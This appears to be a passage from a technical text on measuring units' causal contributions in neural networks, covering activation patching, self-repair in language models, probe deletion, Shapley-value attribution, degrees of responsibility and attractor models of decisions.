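Ablation can show that a network needs a unit's activity. Activation patching can also show whether that activity is enough to produce a particular answer, because the replacement comes from a run that ended differently. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used it on multiple-choice questions as follows:

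1. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is option A.
2. Run it on the same question with the options reordered so that the correct answer is option B, and store the model's activity.
3. Run the first version again, but replace the activity at one place in the network with the stored activity from the second version. Let the rest of the model continue from there.
4. Repeat this for each layer or component of interest.

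The model has to answer both versions correctly. Its output for each option is a logit, a score that it later converts into a probability. To compare components, researchers often express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the difference between the two original runs:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_A}{\Delta_B - \Delta_A}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of B minus the logit of A. For example, the question might ask for the colour of corn.

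| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" is option A | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| "Yellow" is option B | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| First version, with one unit's activity from the second | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The patching score is (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8, and the model's answer has changed from A to B. In this example the answer changes only when the score exceeds 0.6, so a unit with a score of 0.5 would change the logits a lot without changing the answer.

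Such effects can be hard to see in probabilities. If a patch moves $\Delta$ from −6 to −3, its score is 0.3, but with only these two options, the probability of A falls only from 99.8 to 95.3 percent. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both measures, since logits can also reveal components that lower an option's logit when its probability is already close to zero.

The direction of the patch matters when units are redundant. Suppose the model answers B whenever either of two units indicates B. Patching one unit from run B into run A is enough to change the answer, so each unit has a score of 1. But patching one unit from run A into run B does not change the answer, because the other unit still indicates B.

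Patching, like silencing, does not distinguish a unit from a noiseless relay placed just after it. To find out what a layer adds, an experimenter can compare the scores before and after it, or patch only the layer's own output.

### Direct and total effects

A unit can influence the output directly or by changing what later units do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two using definitions from causal inference. If $z$ is a unit's normal activity, $z'$ is its replacement, and $m(z)$ is the activity of the later units when the unit's activity is $z$, the effects on the output $y$ are

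$$\text{total effect} = y(z', m(z')) - y(z, m(z))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(z', m(z)) - y(z, m(z))$$

The experimenter measures a unit's total effect by changing its activity and letting the later units respond, and its direct effect by making the same change while holding the later units at the values they had in the normal run.

A language model adds up its layers' outputs, normalizes the total, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the result. If the normalization stays fixed, researchers can calculate a unit's direct effect on a logit from the unit's output and those weights, without running the model again.

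The difference between total and direct effects matters for finding relays. Suppose the value of unit S, either +1 or −1, determines which of two options the network chooses. Unit C receives this value and adds three times it to the output, and S affects the output only through C. Changing S from +1 to −1 has a total effect of −6 and a direct effect of zero. For the corresponding change to C, both effects are −6. Direct effects therefore attribute the decision entirely to C, the relay, and total effects do not distinguish between the two units.

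If a unit writes straight to the output, its direct effect comes closer to what the unit itself adds. If the ten-unit chain is a running total to which each unit adds only its own feature, removing a unit's output has a direct effect equal in size to that feature, and a relay that adds nothing has a direct effect of zero. But the direct effect misses whatever a unit contributes through other units. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers of a language model had large total effects and almost no direct ones. Identifying S requires its total effect and evidence that C's activity depends only on S. For example, if the question changes while S is held fixed, C should not change.

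### Self-repair

Removing a unit could also disrupt the later units that depend on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. They replaced each layer's output with its output on another prompt, and repeated this for 15 prompts because the effect of a single replacement varied a lot. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

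This happened because later layers changed their output in response. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention component of layer 18, the attention component of layer 20 contributed more to the original answer. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Other components had been lowering the answer's score, or logit, and now lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Unlike the monkeys that recovered over hundreds of trials, the model compensated within a single run, without any learning.

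Two small networks show why this makes ablation scores hard to interpret. In both, the output is the sum of an early unit's activity, which is 3, and a later unit's activity.

| | Early unit | Later unit | Output | Later unit after removing the early one | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each network, removing the early unit has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero. In the network with backup, the early unit produces the whole output in a normal run, but the total effect of zero does not show this. In the network with erasure, the later unit normally cancels the early one, so the total effect of zero correctly describes the early unit's influence. An ablation score alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

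Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was so strong that the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

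Some of this compensation requires no backup unit at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides its running total by a number proportional to the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less, and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor is $S$ before ablation and $S'$ after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

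Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the lost contribution. For one head, on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank in every case after zero ablation, in 99 percent of cases after mean ablation and in 91 percent after resampling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, as a rough average across many layers, normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

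They also found individual neurons that had been lowering the correct token's logit and did so less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt.

Self-repair therefore makes many units look less important than their direct effects suggest. Rushing and Nanda think this matters less if the aim is only to find the main components of a computation, because a few components have much larger effects than the rest and usually remain visible after partial compensation. But self-repair can change the ranking of units with similar effects and hide some units almost completely.

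Partial cancellation is also common when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total in seven families of language models. In five of them, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers altered the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. Some of the drop in self-repair experiments may therefore be the loss of a correction that the model always makes. A layer's output on its own also overstates how much of it remains in the running total.

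### Choosing an option and producing its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model has to choose an option and then produce its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to locate these steps in three models. Their clearest results come from Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They patched its activity at the last token before the answer, using versions of each question with the correct option in different positions.

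On simple questions about colours, patching before layer 24 did not change the answer. Patching the output of layer 24 switched the answer to the position that was correct in the other version. Most of this effect came from a single attention head. Later layers still had access to the original options through earlier tokens, but they did not restore the original answer. Layer 24 was also the most important layer on HellaSwag, a harder set of questions about how a passage continues, although layers 22 and 23 also had small effects.

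After layer 24, the model mostly strengthened a choice it had already made. The logit lens showed the largest rises for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29, so decoding alone would have placed the decision two to five layers too late. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 increased the chosen letter's lead over the others. The MLP layers, which process each token separately, raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts and so had little influence on the choice. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters.

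A further test separated the position of the answer from its label. When the researchers patched between a version labelled with letters and one labelled with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same position, the important layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29.

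The later heads determine how a position becomes a letter, so they contribute to the decision if it is which symbol to write, but only pass it on if it is which option to choose. The choice of option may not begin at the head in layer 24. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens, so this one could choose between the options by selecting which of them to copy from, or it could copy a choice that the model had already made. The early signal of the winning option that Wong and colleagues found makes the second possibility plausible, although changing that signal had almost no effect on the answer. Patching only at the last token cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

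### Information that is readable but apparently unused

A layer's activity represents many variables at once, so researchers often remove or patch only the part that represents the one they are studying. A common method is to train a linear probe for the variable, remove the direction that the probe uses, and see whether the model's performance drops. If performance does not drop, the model seems not to use the variable, even though the probe can read it.

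Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that deleting a probe's direction does not remove the variable. A new probe trained on the remaining activity recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. For example, if two units carry the same variable and the probe reads only one of them, the other still carries it after the deletion. If the model reads only the second unit, its performance will not change, however much it depends on the variable. If the model reads the first, performance will drop although the variable is still available. In one network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

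Jiang then deleted one direction after another, aiming to continue until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71 and 89 percent of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3 percent. One of the most striking changes was in a pretrained Mamba model (a type of recurrent network) that had to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing a single direction had lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of its ability to do the task.

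When an experimenter has changed only one direction, as Xun did in the Pythia models, this weakens any conclusion that the model ignores a variable. Deleting many directions may also remove other information that the task needs. Comparing the result with deleting random directions controls for the number deleted, but not for everything the deleted directions contain. Jiang's method also leaves in place any information that a linear probe cannot read.

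Patching a direction can produce the opposite error, an effect that does not reflect how the model normally works. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues on this problem, which two units can illustrate. Unit $a$ is −1 on one input and +1 on another but has no connection to the output. Unit $b$ drives the output but is zero on both inputs. While the model runs on the first input, an experimenter patches the direction in which $a$ and $b$ rise equally, using its value from the second input. This changes $(a, b)$ from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because $b$ has changed, but the experimenter might conclude that the model uses the information in $a$. In normal runs on these inputs, $a$ has no effect and $b$ stays at zero.

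A patch can also go wrong when the experimenter reads activity at one point in the network and replaces it at another. In Mamba models, each block returns its own output separately from the running total it received, so the complete activity after the block is the sum of the two. Jiang shows that using the running total alone gives the activity from one block earlier. The resulting error was 31 percent of the activity's size in the middle of the network and more than 90 percent at either end.

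Even with these precautions, probes were most accurate several blocks after the point where deleting a single direction did the most damage. This was true of every pretrained model that Jiang tested.

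## Dividing credit among units that act together

Removing one unit at a time shows what each unit adds while all the others are working. These separate effects need not add up to the effect of removing all the units together. When units P and Q both copied the same evidence, removing either one changed no decisions, but removing both reduced the network's accuracy to chance. When units act in series, the separate effects add up to more than the combined effect. For example, when the ten-unit chain is correct on 84 percent of trials, its accuracy is 34 percentage points above chance. Removing any one unit loses all 34 points (counting a missing outcome as a guess), so the ten separate losses add up to 340 points.

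*Shapley values* (2019), a blog post about charitable giving, shows how such sums can mislead. Two donors each give $1,000 to a project that does 15 units of good. The project would have done no good if either donor had withheld the money, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30. If they had funded separate projects worth 10 units each, they would have done 20 units of good, but each could have claimed only 10. Measuring credit by removing one donor at a time therefore makes the worse plan look better to both.

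### The Sprague effect

Removing a second unit can reverse the deficit caused by removing the first. *Seeing without a Scene* describes how James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, which made the cats neglect the opposite side of space. He then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, and the cats began responding to the neglected side again. Cutting the connection between the two colliculi had a similar effect.

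The usual explanation is that the two halves of the brain inhibit each other, so damage to one half leaves the other less inhibited, and it then suppresses what remains on the damaged side. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* adds that the first lesion also impairs circuits it did not directly damage, above all the superior colliculus on the same side. An experimenter who made only the first lesion would conclude that cats need that part of the cortex to notice things on the opposite side. The second lesion shows that other circuits can do this once nothing suppresses them.

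A second removal does not always restore what the first one took away. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* reports that silencing the LGN, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, stopped neurons in the superior colliculus on the same side from responding to visual stimuli. If the opposite colliculus had been suppressing these neurons, silencing it too should have restored their responses, but it did not. This shows that a loss after one removal can come from losing the removed part's own contribution. It does not contradict Sprague's result, because the experiment measured the responses of neurons and not what the animals noticed.

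### The Shapley value

Experimenters must remove units in combination to find out which kind of case they have. The Shapley value turns the results into one number per unit. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members.

Imagine removing every unit and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. Each time a unit returns, the experimenter records how much some quantity, such as accuracy, changes. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

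$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ units, $S$ is any combination of units that excludes unit $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. $v(S)$ is the quantity measured when only the units in $S$ are working. The fraction is the probability that the units in $S$, and no others, return before unit $i$.

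The units' Shapley values add up to the difference in the measured quantity between the intact network and one with every unit removed. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit whose removal never changes the quantity gets zero. A unit's value for the sum of two quantities is the sum of its values for each. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four properties.

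Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, brought the method to neuroscience as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tried it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that had temporarily silenced parts of a brain. The method applies equally to other biological systems. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used it on genes and neurons, where removing one element at a time often has little effect.

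### Four small networks

Because units P and Q are redundant, restoring either one brings back the decision, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each is restored first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

In the ten-unit chain, accuracy stays at chance until the last missing unit is restored. Each unit is the last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the credit, or 3.4 of the 34 percentage points. The variability share also gave each unit a tenth, but for a different reason. A noiseless relay inserted after unit 5 would add no variability, but it would be an eleventh necessary unit, so all eleven would get 1/11 of the credit for accuracy. With ten such relays, the units that add noise would get only half the credit. When applied to accuracy, the Shapley value does not distinguish deciding units from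 relays, and it depends on how finely the experimenter divides the network into units.

A relay can even get most of the credit. Suppose relay R receives the evidence and passes it to A and B, and the signal reaches the output if R and at least one of the other two are working.

| Order of return | Unit whose return restores the signal |
|---|---|
| R, A, B | A |
| R, B, A | B |
| A, R, B | R |
| B, R, A | R |
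| A, B, R | R |
| B, A, R | R |

R gets 2/3 of the credit, and A and B get 1/6 each. R adds no evidence, but no other unit can replace it.

The results change if we divide the output variance of a linear network among its units' own noises. "Removing" a unit now means removing only its own noise while it continues to pass on what it receives. If the noises are independent, the variance with the units in $S$ still noisy is

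$$v(S) = \sum_{i\in S} g_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

A unit then adds $g_i^2\sigma_i^2$ no matter when it returns, so this is its Shapley value. Dividing by the total gives the unit's variability share. Each of the ten noisy units gets a tenth, and any noiseless relay gets zero.

Unlike the variability formula, the Shapley value also handles shared noise. In the earlier example, three units with noise variances of 1 feed the output, and the noises of the first two have a correlation of −0.9. The first unit adds 1 to the variance if it returns before the second, but subtracts 0.8 if it returns after the second, because their noises then mostly cancel. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.1. The second unit also gets 0.1 and the third gets 1, which is 83 percent of the total of 1.2, whereas the variability formula gave each unit a third.

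The Shapley value therefore divides a chosen quantity among units, and the same units can correctly receive different shares of different quantities. In the network where unit A compares the evidence and unit B only adds noise, 98 percent of decisions are correct when the evidence favours one side by 2. The network would always be correct without B's noise, and could only guess without A. If we divide the 48 percentage points above chance, A gets about 49 and B about −1. If we instead present balanced evidence and divide the output variance, B gets all of it.

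### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and combined removals in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had built the network, which scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,652 for a person.

When the researchers removed one neuron at a time, two input neurons seemed to matter most, and removing neuron 0 had little effect. When they then cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. This seems contradictory, because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with the neuron's ten others.

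Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 wins over the other actions too often, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restores the score. This is a Sprague effect in a network with fixed connections, so the effect does not require learning or recovery.

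In a simplified version, the network scores 1 when it plays normally and 0 when it stands still.

| Connections to neuron 0 in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Input and self-connection | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |

Single removals give the self-connection a score of 1 and the input a score of 0. Their Shapley values are +1/2 and −1/2. The input's value is negative because it does harm when the self-connection isn't there to restrain it. Removing the input alone cannot reveal this harm, because the self-connection is still in place. Fakhar and Hilgetag's analysis of the real network gave the same signs. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, and the input from neuron −4 was the only one with a large negative value.

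Neuron 0 ranked first among whole neurons. The account of the two connections does not fully explain this, because removing the neuron removes both connections, and the otherwise intact network plays just as well without it. Its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too. It is debatable whether that makes it the most important neuron in normal play.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The removals that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values. Two kinds of evidence can therefore agree because both come from single removals, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the ranking those removals give.

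A Shapley value on its own does not reveal how units work together. Two redundant units get half each, and so do two units in series. To tell such pairs apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction for every pair of connections:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i\,|\,j\text{ removed}} - \phi_{j\,|\,i\text{ removed}}$$

where $\phi_{(ij)}$ is the value of the two treated as a single unit. For the redundant pair, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For the pair in series it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the simplified game network, the two connections to neuron 0 together gain nothing over having neither, while the input alone costs 1, so their interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1. They also had the strongest positive interaction in the real network. The weaker interactions are less certain, since the researchers used fewer samples for this analysis and chose the cut-off between strong and weak ones arbitrarily.

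### Activity and contribution

The quantity being divided can also be the output at each moment. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) first fed 30 sine waves into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron only added its inputs, each input's contribution was identical to its activity. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through the tanh function, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, the contributions no longer had the same shape as the inputs.

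Suppose a unit's output is the tanh of the sum of its inputs. An input of 1 alone produces tanh(1), or 0.76. Now add an input of 3, remove both, and restore them one at a time. The input of 1 adds 0.76 if it is restored first but only 0.004 if it is restored second, because the output is already close to its maximum. Its contribution is the average over the two orders, 0.38. The input of 3 has halved the contribution of the input of 1 without changing its activity.

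The researchers then removed combinations of units from a recurrent network of 36 units that had learned to continue a chaotic signal. Unit 32 contributed a lot to the output, even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007 and seemed silent next to that of the other units. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative. Some units with nearly identical activity made very different contributions.

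The learned weights explain part of the difference. The output multiplies each unit's activity by its weight. The unit with the largest weight varied little in activity but a great deal in contribution, and the reverse was true of the unit with the smallest weight. The rest of the difference comes from interactions between the units, which change when some units are missing.

Fakhar and colleagues let the network relearn its output weights after each removal to keep it stable, which also affected the size of the contributions. Each contribution therefore partly measures how well the remaining units could take over after this retraining. The researchers report that the retraining did not affect the overall pattern. The network produced a continuous signal and made no decisions, but adding a threshold would make contributions harder to infer from activity, because a threshold is a more extreme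 version of the tanh function.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extend the approach to outputs with thousands of parts, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text. They calculate each unit's contribution to each part of the output.

### Degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have proposed another way to give credit to units that single removals miss. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to say that nobody caused it. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as

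$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that voter. At 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, any of the six could reverse it alone, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on someone, that person's degree is 0.

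We can calculate Shapley values for the same elections by treating a switched vote as a removed one and leaving the losing side's votes as they are.

| Case | Effect of one removal | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant units | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Ten units in series | 1 each | 1/10 each | 1 each |
| R, then A or B | R 1; A and B 0 | R 2/3; A and B 1/6 | R 1; A and B 1/2 |
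| Each winning voter at 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| Each winning voter at 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Each winning voter at 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because they measure how close each unit is to being decisive, not its share of the credit. They suit some purposes better than shares do. For example, Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If every component has a degree of 1/3 or less, the system can survive any two failures.

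Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not account for how many others were equally decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although 99 other voters were just as decisive in the second election. They acknowledge this and mention work on a definition that would use the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases. Neither measure distinguishes units that make the decision from units that only relay it when the units are connected in series.

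They differ more fundamentally when one unit is only a backup for another. In an example Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 because his rock did not hit the bottle. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow a case in which Billy throws and misses.

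A backup unit in a network is in Billy's position. In the earlier example, an early unit produced an output of 3, and a later unit stayed at zero but would produce the 3 itself if the early unit was removed. The Shapley value gives each unit 1.5, so the backup gets half the credit for an output it did not help to produce. Its degree of responsibility would be 0. The Shapley value describes what units can do across many damaged versions of a network, while the degree of responsibility uses hypothetical changes to describe one actual run.

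The degree of responsibility can change from one run to the next. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a related measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. If a voter thinks that 11–0 and 6–5 are equally likely, the degree of blame is the average of 1/6 (for 11–0) and 1 (for 6–5), or about 0.58. An experimenter could average over a network's inputs in the same way.

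### Too many combinations

An exact Shapley value requires a result for every combination of units, and $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations. Seven units have 128, which is manageable, and *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* gives exact values for seven brain subnetworks. However, these values divide up the accuracy of an artificial classifier that takes brain data as input, so they describe what the classifier uses, not what the brain uses.

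Nineteen units have 524,288 possible combinations, and 256 units have about $10^{77}$. Researchers studying patients also cannot choose which combinations to test. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the method to stroke damage in 16 brain regions, which have 65,536 possible combinations, and no hospital will see more than a small fraction of them.

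Early versions of the method needed a measurement or an estimate for every combination. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) introduced variants for larger networks. The common solution now is to average over a random sample of the possible orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders.

A thousand sampled orders may be enough when ten units share the credit, but they are too few when hundreds do. If ten units are all necessary, each has a true value of 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.009. If 256 units are all necessary, each has a true value of 0.004, with a standard error of 0.002, so the sampled ranking would be mostly chance. Sampling works best when a few units have much larger values than the rest.

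Another way to save time is to analyse one layer at a time, as *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) does for a type of network that learns a separate function for each connection. This divides credit only among the neurons within a layer, so a unit doesn't share credit with its relays, and every layer gets the full amount. In the ten-unit chain, where each layer would contain a single unit, all ten would each get 100 percent.

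### What replaces a removed unit

Whether an ablated unit's activity is replaced with zero, its mean or its value from another input matters here, as it does for single ablations. The analysis of the seven brain subnetworks used zero because that was the mean of its data. Fakhar and colleagues cut all of a unit's incoming and outgoing connections.

Even when the network and the quantity stay the same, the replacement can change the result completely. Suppose that we divide the output variance of the ten-unit chain, but remove a unit by holding its activity at zero instead of removing only its noise. A removed unit now blocks everything before it, so the variance equals the number of working units in an unbroken row at the end of the chain. Unit $i$ then has a Shapley value of

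$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{11-i}$$

Unit 1 gets 1 percent of the total, unit 5 gets 6 percent and unit 10 gets 29 percent. Removing only the noise gives each of them 10 percent. Combining removals does not correct the bias towards late units that appeared when we silenced units one at a time.

Combined removals also take a network further from its normal state than single removals do. When units are restored in random order, a given unit returns while, on average, about half of the others are still missing, or about 127 of the other 255 in a language model divided into 256 units. If a model with that many units missing can no longer write sensible text, what the unit adds to it may have little to do with what the unit does in the intact model.

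## Decisions formed by loops

The Shapley value treats a unit as either working or removed for a whole trial. But in a recurrent network, when a unit acts can matter as much as which unit it is, because loops can amplify a small early difference until it determines the outcome.

### How competing units reach a choice

*A Fluctuation-Driven Mechanism for Slow Decision Processes in Reverberant Networks* (Martí, Deco and colleagues, 2008) describes a standard model of a choice between two options, A and B. Each option has its own group of excitatory neurons. Each group excites itself and also drives a shared group of inhibitory neurons, which inhibit both. If group A by chance becomes slightly more active than group B, it excites itself more and drives the inhibitory neurons harder. The added self-excitation lets group A withstand the extra inhibition, but group B weakens. The gap widens until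 A is highly active and B is nearly silent. This state is an attractor, which means the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

A linear version with one unit per group shows what grows. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the units' activities relative to their undecided level. At each step a unit multiplies its own activity by 1.2, and an inhibitory unit subtracts half of the two units' total from both:

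$$x_A(t+1) = 1.2\,x_A(t) - 0.5\,[x_A(t)+x_B(t)] + \eta_A(t)$$

$$x_B(t+1) = 1.2\,x_B(t) - 0.5\,[x_A(t)+x_B(t)] + \eta_B(t)$$

Subtracting and adding the two equations gives the difference $D$ and the sum $S$:

$$D(t+1) = 1.2\,D(t) + \eta_A(t) - \eta_B(t), \qquad S(t+1) = 0.2\,S(t) + \eta_A(t) + \eta_B(t)$$

A difference of 1 becomes 1.2 and then 1.44, while a sum of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and then 0.04. The network chooses A if $D$ is positive at decision time.

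Neither unit's activity grows this way by itself. If an experimenter holds B at zero, A's activity is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, because the inhibition that A triggers then outweighs its self-excitation.

The inhibitory unit's contribution is even harder to detect. Its activity follows the sum of A and B, which is unrelated to their difference if A and B are equally noisy, so its choice probability is 0.5. Its own noise reaches A and B equally and cancels in the difference, so its variability share is zero. Yet without it, A and B would grow independently, and on half of all trials both would end up high or both low.

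Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, show that much larger networks behave in the same way. As the input common to both options rises, the undecided state eventually becomes unstable. Near that point, one pattern of activity grows while all others quickly die away. They write the pattern as $(1, -1, 0, \dots, 0)$, where the first two entries are the competing groups and the zeros are all the groups that favour neither option. A single number $X$, the strength of this pattern, then describes the developing decision:

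$$\frac{dX}{dt} = b + \mu X + \gamma X^3 + \sigma\,\xi(t)$$

Here $b$ is proportional to the difference between the inputs for the two options, $\mu$ increases with the input they share, and $\sigma\,\xi(t)$ is noise. When $\mu$ is positive, $X$ moves away from zero. If $\gamma$ is negative, the cubic term stops this growth. With balanced evidence, $X$ then settles near one of the two values $\pm\sqrt{\mu/|\gamma|}$.

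### Unrolling the loop in time

Each time step can be treated as one unit of a feedforward chain. Suppose that the linear network starts with no difference and decides after ten steps, and that at each step the difference receives noise $\varepsilon_k$ with a variance of 1. The later steps each multiply this noise by 1.2, so the final difference is

$$D_{10} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} 1.2^{\,10-k}\,\varepsilon_k$$

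Squaring the factors gives each step's contribution to the variance. The first step contributes $1.2^{18}$, or 26.6, and the last contributes 1, out of a total of 84.9.

| Step | Share of final variance | Trials on which the difference already has its final sign | Choice of A after adding 1 to the difference | Decisions changed by resetting the difference to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 71% | 19% |
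| 3 | 15% | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| 5 | 7% | 88% | 61% | 38% |
| 9 | 2% | 97% | 55% | 47% |
| 10 | 1% | 100% | 54% | no outcome |

Noise that enters at the first two steps supplies more than half of the variance. Noise that enters at the last step supplies only about 1 percent, although the difference at that step matches the decision perfectly. Of the two interventions in the table, a push of fixed size has the most effect early, because the loop has more time to amplify it, while resetting the difference has the most effect late, as silencing did in the ten-unit chain.

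The strength of the loop determines how much each time step contributes to the decision. With a factor of 1, each step contributes 10 percent, as in the ten-unit chain. With a factor of 0.8, the effect of earlier input fades, so the first step contributes 0.7 percent and the last 36 percent. Holding B at zero in the two-unit network lowers the factor from 1.2 to 0.7 and raises the last step's share from 1 to 51 percent. The experimenter would then be measuring a network that weights late steps most, whereas the intact network weights early steps most.

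Koulakov and colleagues found that the patterns that fade most slowly contribute most to the output variance. A pattern that grows instead of fading contributes even more. It never settles, so their equation for a settled network has no solution, but each pattern's share of the variance at any moment is still well defined. They also point out that a loop of strength 1 can be useful. Without noise, it would hold a value indefinitely, and if one unit received a steady input, the loop would add that input to the stored value on every circuit. Such a loop accumulates evidence, and they give LIP as a likely example.

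They also argue that many units can influence the decision only if a pattern extends over many units. If groups A and B each have 100 equally noisy neurons, one neuron supplies 1/200 of the noise at every step. Its noise at the first step then accounts for 0.16 percent of the final variance, and its noise at the last step accounts for 0.006 percent.

### Early and late silencing

Real activity cannot grow forever. A cubic term like Roxin and Ledberg's gives the difference two attractors:

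$$D(t+1) = 1.2\,D(t) - 0.002\,D(t)^3$$

Without noise, any positive difference up to 10 grows to 10, and any negative one down to −10 falls to −10. Near either value, a small disturbance shrinks to about 0.6 of its size at each step. The effect of a push therefore depends on the difference at the time. Lowering the difference by 4 when it is 3 takes it to −1 and reverses the decision, but when it is 10, the same push takes it only to 6, and it climbs back above 9 in five steps.

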